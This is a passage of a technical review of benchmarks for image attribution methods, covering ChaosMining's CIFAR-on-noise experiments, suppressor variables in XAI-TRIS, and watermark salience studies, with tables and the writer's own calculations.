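The informative part of an image can be anywhere in it, whereas a column in a table has the same meaning in every row. The image part of ChaosMining (June 2024) compares fixed and changing positions. Shi and colleagues pasted 32×32-pixel photographs from CIFAR-10 onto noisy 224×224-pixel backgrounds and trained networks to classify the photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph fills 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels, so there are 48 noise pixels for every predictive one.

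The background is either random Gaussian noise or a photograph of a flower, and neither is related to the label. The small photograph is either at the centre of every image or at a random position in each one. This gives four conditions, each with 50,000 training images and 10,000 validation images. No flower photograph appears in both the training and validation sets.

Shi and colleagues tested six convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image, and two vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and learn how the patches relate. They trained each model for 30 passes over the data and ran every experiment five times. They describe the models as trained from scratch in the abstract but call the image models pre-trained in the appendix. The transformers' low accuracy fits training from scratch better.

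### From a map to a box

Shi and colleagues blur each map with a Gaussian filter (standard deviation six pixels), then draw the smallest rectangle around the 1,024 highest pixels. They score the map by the overlap (intersection over union) between this rectangle and the true square.

The rectangle makes this an odd measure. The table shows the scores it would give four simple maps of an image with the photograph at the centre. These scores are calculated from the scoring rule and don't come from the paper.

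| Attribution map before blurring | Size of the box | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores on the whole photograph, zero elsewhere | 34 × 34 | 0.89 |
| All attribution on one pixel at the photograph's centre | 37 × 37 | 0.75 |
| Equal scores on the photograph and on a 12 × 12 patch of background near a corner | more than 100 × 100 | below 0.1 |
| Scores spread so widely that the box is the whole image | 224 × 224 | 0.02 |

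Even a flawless map can't score 1, because blurring pushes some of the top pixels just outside the square. A map that marks a single pixel scores nearly as high as one that marks the whole photograph, so the score gives little information about which parts of the photograph the method marked.

Stray pixels reduce the overlap far more. Blurring removes a lone bright pixel in the background unless it scores about 100 times as high as the pixels in the photograph. But a background patch of 12 by 12 pixels remains after blurring, and a few of its pixels then enter the top 1,024 and stretch the box across half the image. The overlap drops sharply even though nearly all the top pixels are inside the photograph. A low average overlap can therefore come from maps that are mostly right with one bad patch, or from maps that are wrong everywhere.

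AlexNet and VGG13 both ended at exactly 10% accuracy in all four conditions, which is chance for ten classes, so their scores show what failure looks like on this scale. Their saliency maps scored 0.021 in every run, as expected if the box always covered the whole image. The other three methods scored between 0.006 and 0.023 on these two networks. Values below 0.02 are possible because a small box that misses the photograph scores zero.

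### Results in the four conditions

The table gives the average accuracy and overlap for two of the convolutional networks and both transformers. The number in each transformer's name is its patch width in pixels.

| Network | Background | Position | Accuracy | Saliency | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | noise | centre | 83.4% | 0.738 | 0.566 | 0.601 | 0.748 |
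| DenseNet121 | noise | random | 82.1% | 0.699 | 0.367 | 0.372 | 0.362 |
| DenseNet121 | flowers | centre | 85.6% | 0.767 | 0.645 | 0.658 | 0.857 |
| DenseNet121 | flowers | random | 84.2% | 0.681 | 0.599 | 0.608 | 0.400 |
| ResNet50 | noise | centre | 83.2% | 0.656 | 0.326 | 0.457 | 0.682 |
| ResNet50 | noise | random | 82.1% | 0.681 | 0.289 | 0.207 | 0.334 |
| ResNet50 | flowers | centre | 87.7% | 0.762 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.863 |
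| ResNet50 | flowers | random | 85.1% | 0.675 | 0.565 | 0.613 | 0.417 |
| ViT-B/16 | noise | centre | 48.1% | 0.085 | 0.148 | 0.117 | 0.369 |
| ViT-B/16 | noise | random | 24.5% | 0.049 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| ViT-B/16 | flowers | centre | 52.5% | 0.671 | 0.364 | 0.485 | 0.752 |
| ViT-B/16 | flowers | random | 22.6% | 0.178 | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.097 |
| ViT-L/32 | noise | centre | 53.3% | 0.201 | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.709 |
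| ViT-L/32 | noise | random | 17.1% | 0.043 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| ViT-L/32 | flowers | centre | 53.8% | 0.723 | 0.273 | 0.375 | 0.542 |
| ViT-L/32 | flowers | random | 13.9% | 0.101 | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.057 |

Shi and colleagues were surprised that flower backgrounds did less harm than random noise. Every convolutional network that learned the task was a few points more accurate with flowers. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also improved greatly, in one case from 0.207 to 0.613. Saliency is a partial exception to the paper's claim that every attribution method did better on structured backgrounds. With the photograph at random positions, saliency's overlap was slightly lower on flowers than on noise for DenseNet121, ResNet18 and ResNet50.

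It isn't clear that the flowers were easier because of their structure. The flower dataset's training split has only 1,020 photographs, so each flower appears behind about 49 different small photographs, with different labels. A network learns from this repetition to ignore the background. Fresh Gaussian noise makes every training image unique, and a network can use it to memorise individual images. Shi and colleagues also used only one strength of noise, and fainter noise might have done less harm than the flowers. The result therefore applies to these two backgrounds, not to random and structured noise in general.

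Fixing the photograph's position raised the convolutional networks' accuracy by only one to three percentage points. The transformers learned little unless the position was fixed. On flower backgrounds, ViT-L/32's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 13.9%, barely above chance, when the position varied.

The patches explain part of this. A photograph at the centre covers pixels 96 to 127 in each direction, which is exactly one patch of ViT-L/32 or four patches of ViT-B/16, so the transformer can learn to use only those patches. At a random position, the photograph almost always straddles patch borders, so some patches contain both photograph and background. Shi and colleagues suggest this mixing as one cause, along with weak encoding of position. They think ViT-B/16 did better than ViT-L/32 when the photograph moved because its patches are smaller.

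The networks made so few correct predictions at random positions that low overlap there is almost no evidence about the attribution methods. At the centre, ViT-L/32 was about 53% accurate on both backgrounds, yet saliency's overlap was 0.201 on noise and 0.723 on flowers. Feature ablation reached 0.709 on noise with the same networks, so their output clearly depended on the central patch, but saliency failed to isolate it. Either explanation error or stray patches distorting the box caused saliency's low overlap, which weakens the paper's claim that attribution quality closely follows accuracy.

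### Does saliency nearly always win?

Excluding AlexNet and VGG13, Shi and colleagues' tables cover 24 combinations of network and condition for images. Saliency had the highest overlap in 13 of them, feature ablation in nine and DeepLIFT in two. These results support a narrower claim than their statement that saliency "almost always outperforms the other three methods" on images.

Saliency came first in ten of the 12 combinations with random positions but in only three of the 12 with the photograph at the centre, and in two of those three it led feature ablation by 0.004 or less. It beat both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients in 20 of the 24 combinations. The four exceptions were the transformers on random noise.

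Saliency also varied less between runs. For GoogLeNet with centred photographs on noise, saliency averaged 0.703 with a standard deviation of 0.012, while integrated gradients averaged 0.302 with a standard deviation of 0.207. With integrated gradients, training that network once could have given a good map or a useless one.

### The ablation grid

Ablating pixels one at a time would take 50,176 runs of the network per image, so Shi and colleagues ablated 49 square cells of 32 by 32 pixels, arranged in a seven-by-seven grid. The middle cell covers pixels 96 to 127 in each direction, which is exactly where the centred photograph is.

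With the photograph at the centre, feature ablation therefore only has to pick the right cell out of 49, because that cell's borders match the photograph's outline. A map in which only that cell is high is the same as the flawless map in the scoring example, which gets 0.89. ResNet50's score of 0.863 on flowers means that ablation found the middle cell nearly every time. Saliency, which got 0.762, had a harder task because it scores each pixel separately.

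At random positions the grid becomes a disadvantage, because the photograph usually lies across four cells. A box around the cell that overlaps the photograph most would score about 0.41 on average over all positions, and about 0.14 in the worst case, when the four cells share the photograph equally. These figures are also original calculations and ignore the blurring. On flower backgrounds, feature ablation scored between 0.381 and 0.417 for the four convolutional networks that learned the task, so it seems to have found the right area about as well as its grid allowed.

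With flower backgrounds, ablation succeeded when the photographs were centred but came last for all four convolutional networks when they were moved, even though the networks' accuracy fell by less than three points. Alignment with the grid accounts for both results. The paper suggests instead that ablation succeeded because patches handle structured noise better than single pixels do, since the pixels in a patch belong together. But this doesn't explain the second result, because the flowers were just as structured when the photographs were moved.

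A simple check would be to shift the grid by half a cell and repeat the test on centred photographs. Smaller cells won't necessarily fix the problem. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution methods respond to their settings, slid square patches over a picture of a tennis ball 19 pixels wide on a blank background. The region marked as important grew with the patch and could become larger than the ball. When the patch was much smaller than the object, the map tended to be blank because covering so little barely changed the output.

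Vision transformers also divide the image into a grid of patches, and the patch outlines can show up in attribution maps. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) suppresses these artifacts by averaging attributions over several transformed versions of the image. Similarly, averaging ablation maps over several shifted grids might make ablation's score depend less on the photograph's position.

### Settings that hold back integrated gradients

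Shi and colleagues approximated the integral in integrated gradients with ten steps, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues found that a close approximation usually needed 20 to 300. Ten may be too few for a deep network whose slopes change quickly between the baseline and the image. But DeepLIFT, which doesn't use these steps, did about as badly, so a coarse approximation can't fully explain the poor results.

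Both methods' scores scale with each pixel's distance from the baseline of zero. In Gaussian noise that distance varies randomly between pixels, which could give a few background pixels very high scores. This may be why both methods improved so much when flowers replaced the noise. Zero is also an odd replacement value for feature ablation on noisy backgrounds, because blanking a cell leaves a smooth square of 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as the photographs the network has learned to detect. The benchmark doesn't include tests with other baselines, which would show how much the choice of zero matters.

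### Rank and share in images

As with tables, a method can find the right region and still place most of its attribution elsewhere. If every background pixel scored a tenth as much as every pixel in the photograph, the overlap would still be 0.89, because the photograph's pixels would rank first. But the background would hold 83% of the total attribution. ChaosMining's image results don't include noise mass, so saliency may place a large amount of attribution on the background despite its good overlap.

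An earlier test shows that this concern is realistic. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used images with two blocks, one containing a handwritten digit that determines the class and the other a square patch that carries no information. The gradients of an ordinary fully connected network and an ordinary ResNet18 highlighted both blocks in all the images. When the researchers trained the same architectures to withstand small deliberate changes to the input, the gradients highlighted only the digit. The attribution method was the same in both cases, so the attribution on the patch came from how the ordinary networks were trained.

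### Newer tests

No published study appears to have repeated ChaosMining's image experiment with pretrained networks. The closest recent design is in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026), which placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes varied in colour, size, angle and position, and all six classes had the same range of backgrounds, so the background could not reveal the class.

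All four of their networks reached about 99% accuracy. One of them, Swin-Tiny, is a transformer, so transformers can learn to find an object at random positions against a busy background. Another, VGG11, is a close relative of the VGG13 that learned nothing in ChaosMining. Shi and colleagues had blamed VGG13's failure on its lack of skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, but VGG11 lacks them too. But recognising simple shapes is easier than telling cats from dogs in tiny photographs, so these results don't show that the same networks would have solved ChaosMining.

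Domeniconi and colleagues compared each map with the exact outline of the shape, which avoids the problems of a bounding box. They used ten attribution methods, mainly to judge other quality measures, and did not include plain saliency or feature ablation. The evidence for saliency's lead at random positions therefore still comes from the 2024 experiments.

Researchers who work with pretrained networks more often use the grid pointing game, in which they join several photographs of different classes into one image. *How to Probe* (2025) gives the score for each photograph as

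L = positive attribution inside the photograph's cell / positive attribution in the whole image

where the attribution is for that photograph's class. With a grid of two by two, evenly spread attribution would score 0.25. *DAVE* (2026) applies this test to pretrained vision transformers with frozen weights, and includes integrated gradients and input times gradient among its comparisons.

This is a milder test of noise than ChaosMining, with three irrelevant pixels for every relevant one instead of 48. The other photographs are also not pure noise, because the network has learned their classes, and a dog may properly lower its score for "cat". *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) addressed a related weakness with two variants, DiFull and DiPart, that put photographs of the same class in opposite corners. This makes it possible to detect a method that highlights anything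 typical of the class, whether or not the model used it for the prediction.

Results from pretrained networks also suggest that a ranking of methods may not hold for a different architecture. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, both convolutional and transformer, using real photographs. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. Class activation maps, which show where the network's late layers respond to a class, scored highest on most networks when they were compared with a bounding box around the object. A stricter comparison with the object's exact pixels showed that much of this success arose because the box gave high scores to maps that located the object only roughly.

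## Image test: shapes in correlated noise

A model can have a good reason to use a feature that has no association with the target. Suppose one sensor records a signal z, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability, mixed with interference η. A second sensor records only the interference:

x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The target is z. Since η is independent of z, x₂ alone predicts the target no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ equals z, so the best linear model has weights of 1 and −1 and never makes an error. This makes x₂ a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target but helps a model remove noise from another feature.

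The noise columns in the tabular tests got their weights from estimation error, which shrinks as rows are added, but the weight on x₂ stays at −1 with any amount of data. Suppressors are likely in real photographs, where an object and its background share lighting. ChaosMining's images had practically none, because each small photograph replaced the background beneath it and so contained no background noise to remove.

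### How much attribution a suppressor receives

Saliency gives both x₁ and x₂ a score of 1. With a baseline of zero, the value-multiplied methods give x₁ a score of z + η and x₂ a score of −η. If z is 1 and η is 3, the scores are 4 and −3, which add up to the correct output of 1. If η is −3, the scores are −2 and 3, so x₁, the only informative feature, looks like evidence against the right class, and x₂, the suppressor, looks like evidence for it.

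The table shows average absolute scores for normally distributed interference with standard deviation σ. The figures follow from the two equations.

| σ | Average score of x₁ | Average score of x₂ | x₂ relative to x₁ | Best accuracy without x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.40 | 40% | 98% |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 68% | 84% |
| 3 | 2.53 | 2.39 | 95% | 63% |
| 10 | 8.02 | 7.98 | 99.5% | 54% |

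When the interference is three times as strong as the signal, x₂ receives about 95% as much attribution as x₁. It is also very useful at that level of interference, since accuracy would drop from 100% to 63% without it.

The version of SHAP that is true to the data reduces the attribution to x₂ but does not remove it. It gives x₂ half the difference between z and the best estimate of z from x₁ alone. With σ = 3, z = 1 and η = 3, the scores are 0.71 for x₁ and 0.29 for x₂. Averaged over all rows, x₂ receives about 45% of the attribution.

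### Linear models

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this happens in images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class changed the pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class changed the upper left and upper right corners. A model could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left. Every pixel also contained correlated Gaussian noise.

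The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. At the highest strength, where the signal made up 8% of the mixture, the classifiers were almost perfect. They scored each attribution map by its ROC-AUC for separating signal pixels from the rest, where chance is 0.5.

LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6 even when the classifiers were nearly perfect. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the predictions worsen. SHAP did moderately well, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through a network layer by layer. Permutation importance and LRP gave much less attribution to the lower left corner, which contained only signal, than to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor.

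The best maps came from methods that use the training data as well as the model. The simplest of these, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the two-sensor example, this gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Pattern and PatternNet, which extends the idea to neural networks, had nearly perfect ROC-AUC at the highest signal strength.

Their success is partly due to the choice of ground truth. The correct pixels are those where the signal's pattern is nonzero, and Pattern estimates that same pattern. PatternNet's maps for single images also looked much like its average map and little like the images they explained. This is harmless when the signal always appears in the same place, but it would be a problem in photographs of moving objects.

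Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced the simulations with formulas. In their version of the two-feature problem, the noise in x₁ has standard deviation s₁, x₂ has standard deviation s₂, and the correlation between the two noises is c. The best linear model then has

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

Saliency, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP give x₂ a nonzero score unless c is zero. Pattern gives it zero, as does FIRM, which measures how much the model's average output varies with the value of one feature.

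In one of their cases, the suppressor's weight is about 0.9 and the informative feature's is about 0.4. These weights depend on the features' units, and the suppressor's is larger only because x₂ varies much less than x₁. After standardisation, it is 57% of the informative feature's weight. In general, the standardised ratio is |c|·s₁/√(1 + s₁²), which is always below 1. So when both features in this two-feature problem have the same scale, the suppressor's saliency can approach that of the feature it cleans but never exceed it, although this limit does not hold for images with many pixels.

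### The XAI-TRIS images

Clark, Wilming and Haufe extended the test to nonlinear problems in *XAI-TRIS*, released in 2023 and later published in the journal *Machine Learning*. Its four classification problems use images of 64 by 64 pixels that contain T- and L-shaped tetrominoes, which are shapes made of four square blocks.

| Problem | What determines the class |
|---|---|
| Linear | a T near the upper left corner for one class, an L near the lower right for the other |
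| Multiplicative | the same shapes in the same places, but they rescale the background instead of adding to it |
| Moving shape | a smaller T or L at a random position, rotated by a random multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | both shapes in every image, each added or subtracted; the class depends on whether the signs match |

Except in the multiplicative problem, each image is a weighted sum:

x = α · shape + (1 − α) · background

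The researchers first scale the shapes and backgrounds to the same overall power, so α sets the amplitude signal-to-noise ratio. At α = 0.03, the shape has about a thousandth of the background's power, or −30 dB.

The background is white noise (independent Gaussian values), heavily blurred white noise, or a greyscale photograph from ImageNet. Blurring creates suppressors because it turns each pixel into an average of the noise around it, so nearby pixels share most of their noise. The benchmark's filter has a standard deviation of 10 pixels, which gives two pixels five apart a correlation of about 0.94.

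A pixel inside the shape is then like x₁, and a pixel just outside it is like x₂. Subtracting the outside pixel from the inside one removes about two thirds of the noise's amplitude and keeps the shape. The outside pixel is a suppressor because it carries no information about the class by itself. It would be useless in white noise, where the noise in neighbouring pixels is uncorrelated.

### Models and signal strength

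Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on every problem, and logistic regression on the linear one. They tried 20 values of α for each problem and background to find one at which the models averaged at least 80% accuracy. Each dataset had 40,000 images, including 2,000 for testing. The attribution tests used only test images that every suitable model classified correctly.

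| Problem | Background | α | Logistic regression | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | white | 0.03 | 89.7% | 87.9% | 90.1% |
| Linear | blurred | 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Linear | ImageNet | 0.1 | 87.5% | 86.2% | 93.9% |
| Multiplicative | white | 0.64 | – | 85.8% | 100% |
| Multiplicative | blurred | 0.04 | – | 89.2% | 98.5% |
| Multiplicative | ImageNet | 0.3 | – | 91.2% | 91.3% |
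| Moving shape | white | 0.575 | – | 88.9% | 100% |
| Moving shape | blurred | 0.375 | – | 99.5% | 100% |
| Moving shape | ImageNet | 0.6 | – | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| XOR | white | 0.1 | – | 99.9% | 100% |
| XOR | blurred | 0.1 | – | 100% | 100% |
| XOR | ImageNet | 0.2 | – | 99.9% | 100% |

The linear problem gives strong indirect evidence that the models use the correlations in the noise. Relative to the noise, the shape had less than half as much power on the blurred background as on the white one, yet accuracy rose from about 90% to 100%. On white noise, no classifier could exceed about 82% at α = 0.02. This ceiling is this report's own calculation, based on how the images are built. The models must have removed most of the blurred noise, probably by using the pixels around the shape.

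### Sixteen methods and four maps that ignore the model

Of the 16 attribution methods, six use gradients or something close to them: saliency, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change how gradients pass back through a network's nonlinear units, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the output of guided backpropagation by a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Four approximate Shapley values: Shapley sampling, Kernel SHAP, Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP. The other six are LIME, permutation importance, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition (which is related to LRP), PatternNet, and PatternAttribution, a variant of PatternNet that multiplies patterns by weights.

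Clark and colleagues compared these with four maps that don't use the model. Two come from the Sobel and Laplace filters, which are standard tools for finding edges in an image. The third consists of random numbers, and the fourth is the absolute values of the image itself. If an attribution method can't beat these maps, using the model gives it no advantage in locating the shape.

The earth mover's distance measures how far attribution would have to move to cover the shape evenly. The score is

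1 − (average distance moved) / (largest distance between two pixels)

The largest distance is about 89 pixels, so a map whose attribution has to move 10 pixels on average scores 0.89. Bad maps also score fairly high. For a small shape at the centre of the image, a map that spreads attribution evenly over all the pixels would score about 0.75.

Importance mass accuracy is the share of total attribution that falls on the correct pixels, which equals one minus noise mass. The correct pixels include the shape's slightly blurred edges. For the problems with fixed shapes, they also include the positions of both the T and the L, because the absence of a shape is informative too. Attribution spread evenly over the image would score roughly 0.21 on those problems and 0.04 on the moving shape. The metric doesn't penalise a method for marking only part of a shape, which is fair when the model used only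 that part.

### Results by background, problem and model

The paper shows its attribution scores as box plots, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size. In most cases, the methods did worse on blurred noise than on white noise, and the drop was largest for the share of attribution on the moving shape.

This supports the idea that suppressors draw attribution to the background, but signal strength also differs in most comparisons. For the moving shape, the ratio of signal power to noise power was about five times as high on white noise as on blurred noise. XOR is the only problem with the same α on both backgrounds and nearly perfect models on each, so it is the fairest comparison.

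The Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods on blurred backgrounds in both the XOR and moving-shape problems. It beat all of them for the fully connected network on the moving shape. It also gave the best maps of the moving shape for both networks in a smaller version of the benchmark with 8-by-8 images.

The Laplace filter succeeds because it subtracts the average of a pixel's neighbours from the pixel, which cancels smooth noise and leaves the shape's edges. A network could use the same subtraction, with the neighbours as suppressors. The Laplace map records the result at the central pixel, whereas saliency would also give scores to the neighbours, because the network's output depends on them. An attribution method can therefore score lower than the filter even when it describes the network correctly.

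The methods did better on precision at k, where most of them beat the four comparison maps in most combinations of problem and model. The paper's claim that popular methods are "often unable to significantly outperform" random maps and edge filters is therefore strongest for particular backgrounds and metrics.

No method was best throughout. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear and XOR problems, where the shapes never move, but worse when the shape moved, as expected of methods that rely on average patterns. LIME rarely produced a sensible map at 64 by 64 pixels and did better on the small images. Gradient SHAP, Deep SHAP and Shapley sampling gave very similar results in most cases.

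The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of method in some problems. All three models had similar attribution scores on the linear problem. Explanations of the convolutional network were much better when the shape moved, but explanations of the fully connected network were relatively better for the fixed shapes in the multiplicative and XOR problems. On blurred backgrounds with a moving shape, the quality of the explanations differed greatly between the two networks, even though they were 99.5% and 100% accurate.

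Clark and colleagues advise caution about the moving-shape results, because the models needed a high α to solve that problem. The shapes in those images are unusually easy to see, which also helps the edge filters.

### What counts as an important feature?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026) that any attribution to a suppressor is a false positive. They propose the statistical association property, which requires every feature that a method marks as important to have a statistical association with the target.

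One of their examples is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model adjusts for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the model subtracts this from the reading. A reading of 140 is then 20 too high for a 40-year-old but normal for an 80-year-old. Age affects every prediction, even though the disease is equally common at all ages.

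A doctor who sees a large score for age would be mistaken to conclude that age causes the disease, or that the model is wrong because it uses an irrelevant fact. Haufe and colleagues argue that people want attributions for checking models, making discoveries and choosing treatments, and that all three require knowing whether a feature is related to the target. They also point out that weights of 1 and −1 have a different meaning when the features are independent, because each feature then contributes its own information about the target. Whether the features are independent can't be determined from the model alone.

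The same example also supports the opposing view, that an attribution should report whatever the model uses. If an explanation mentioned only blood pressure, the 80-year-old could not see why the model gave her a different result from a 40-year-old with the same reading. An engineer would also need to know that the model relies on age, because a wrong date of birth would produce a wrong diagnosis. In the two-sensor example, if the second sensor broke and always returned zero, accuracy would fall from 100% to 63% at σ = 3, and an explanation that left out x₂ would hide this risk.

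Recent work on Shapley values continues to defend this use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says the true-to-the-model version credits only features the model uses. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states the corresponding rule that a feature gets a score of zero if it never changes the prediction. A suppressor changes the prediction when the other features stay fixed, so by this standard it should get a nonzero score. Sarpong and Commey consider the true-to-the-model version natural for debugging.

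The two sides agree on more than their definitions suggest. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), which Haufe co-wrote, adds that a model needn't be corrected just because it uses a suppressor. A hiring model might give weight to a protected attribute because this removes the attribute's influence from other features. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a suppressor should be called "important" without further explanation.

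A drawback of being true to the model is that it can require inputs that can't occur when features are correlated. In the two-sensor example, x₁ and x₂ always differ by 1. To score x₂ in the row (4, 3), feature ablation runs the model on (4, 0), which can't occur, and gets an output of 4, although the real outputs are always −1 or 1. Sarpong and Commey trace this objection to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who argued that such inputs produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. But they also cite Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who argued that the alternative confuses association with causation.

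### Where the association test fails

The XOR problem shows that testing each feature's association with the target is too strict. In both classes, a pixel of the T is lighter than the background in half the images and darker in the other half. By itself, the pixel is unrelated to the class, just like a suppressor, so marking it as important would violate the association property. *XAI-TRIS* counts the pixel as correct only because its definition also includes features associated with the target "by construction".

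*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) tries to solve this problem using causal structure. In the two-sensor example, both the signal and the interference affect x₁, which makes x₁ a "collider". Once x₁ is known, the interference gives information about the signal. For example, if x₁ is 4, an interference of 3 means that z is 1, and an interference of 5 means that z is −1. Martin and Haufe use such paths through a collider to define suppressors.

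In the XOR images, the class influences how the brightness of the T relates to that of the L, but it doesn't influence the background. That distinguishes the pixels in the shapes from suppressors in the background. A researcher who generated the images knows this. With real data, telling the two apart requires knowledge or assumptions about how the features and the target were generated, which an attribution method doesn't get from the trained model.

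### Attempts to remove suppressors from explanations

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal, which adapts Pattern to single predictions of nonlinear models. Haufe and colleagues report that it improved results on the *XAI-TRIS* problems and say that it has the association property under certain conditions.

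Another approach is to whiten the data before training. Whitening makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, which should leave a model with less shared noise to remove. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests this idea by applying several whitening methods to the blurred *XAI-TRIS* backgrounds. Some of these methods match each transformed pixel to an original one, so the attribution can still be displayed on the image.

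The two-sensor example suggests that the choice of whitening method matters a lot. With σ = 3, symmetric whitening, which keeps the new features as close as possible to the old ones, gives weights of 0.8 and −0.6. Saliency would still place 43% of the attribution at x₂'s position, compared with 50% before whitening. The transformed x₂ contains part of the signal, so a score there is not a false positive for the transformed data but would look like one on the original image.

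Whitening the features one after another can do better or worse, depending on the order. If x₂ comes first, removing from x₁ whatever x₂ predicts leaves exactly z, which receives all the attribution. Starting with x₁ instead places 75% of the attribution at x₂'s position. The analyst must already know which feature is the suppressor to choose the right order.

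## Image test: watermarks that say nothing about the class

In one of the best-known successes of attribution methods, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) saw a photographer's watermark in the attribution map of a network that classified pictures of horses and cars, then found that the mark was specific to one class. The network had apparently learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the task. But watermarks are often bright and sharp-edged, so the method might have highlighted the mark even if the network had learned nothing from it.

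Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this possibility in *Feature salience*, released in February 2026. They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and laid a translucent logo over some of them. The logo covers 1,983 pixels, or 12% of the picture. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each of three versions of the data:

- confounded, in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark
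- balanced, in which half of each class has it
- clean, in which no picture has it

In one set of experiments the watermark was always at the top centre, and in another its position varied.

### Did the networks learn different things?

The comparison works only if the three kinds of network treat the watermark differently. The table shows each kind's ROC-AUC for telling dogs from cats when the watermark's position varied.

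| Training data | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.918 | 0.793 | 0.869 |
| Balanced | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.888 |
| Clean | 0.836 | 0.850 | 0.897 |

The three test sets use the same photographs, so only the watermarks can explain the differences within a row. The confounded networks dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, which shows that they relied on it. The balanced networks performed about equally well on all three sets.

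### Four hypotheses

The researchers measured the watermark's relative importance, which is the average absolute attribution per watermark pixel divided by the average across all pixels in the image. A value of 1 means the two averages are equal. A value of 2 means the watermark gets about 24% of the total attribution, and the highest possible value is about 8.3. They computed this for the same test photographs with and without the watermark.

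They considered four main hypotheses about what drives attribution, which predict different scores for a visible watermark.

| Driver of attribution | Confounded network | Balanced network | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness: the watermark predicts the class | high | low | low |
| Suppression: the network uses the area to remove the watermark's effect | high | high | low |
| Novelty: the network never saw a watermark in training | low | low | high |
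| Visual salience: the watermark is bright or has strong contrast | high | high | high |

If informativeness explained the scores, the top centre should also score fairly high in the confounded networks when the watermark is missing, because its absence suggests a cat.

### Attribution to the watermark

The study tested deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of LRP. LRP-αβ, unlike LRP-ε, treats positive and negative contributions separately. The table gives the average relative importance for cat photographs with the watermark at the top centre. Values for dog photographs were slightly lower throughout.

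| Method | Confounded network | Balanced network | Clean network | Same area without the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 to 1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03 to 1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03 to 1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08 to 1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99 to 1.13 |
| Laplace edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
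| Brightness of the image itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 |

Every method gave the watermark extra attribution in every kind of network. Across all three kinds, the presence of a watermark explained between 45% (deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variance in relative importance. Whether training was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

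The 2% to 3% figure understates the effect of informativeness on the averages, because the calculation includes images without a watermark, and the large difference between images with and without one dominates the variance. Adding the watermark to a cat photograph raised its relative importance under integrated gradients by 0.78 in the confounded networks and 0.69 in the balanced ones, a difference of 13%. For LRP-αβ, the increases were 1.10 and 0.79, a difference of 39%. An analyst could detect this difference by averaging many maps from both kinds of network. But someone checking a single network normally has no balanced network to compare it with, and the scores of individual images overlap heavily.

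Visual salience doesn't fully explain the results either, because the clean networks gave the watermark the most attribution under every method even though the test images were identical. The kind of training explained up to 33% of the variance in the comparison of clean and balanced networks. The researchers argue that salience matters most but concede that novelty and informativeness may both contribute.

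### Inverting the colours

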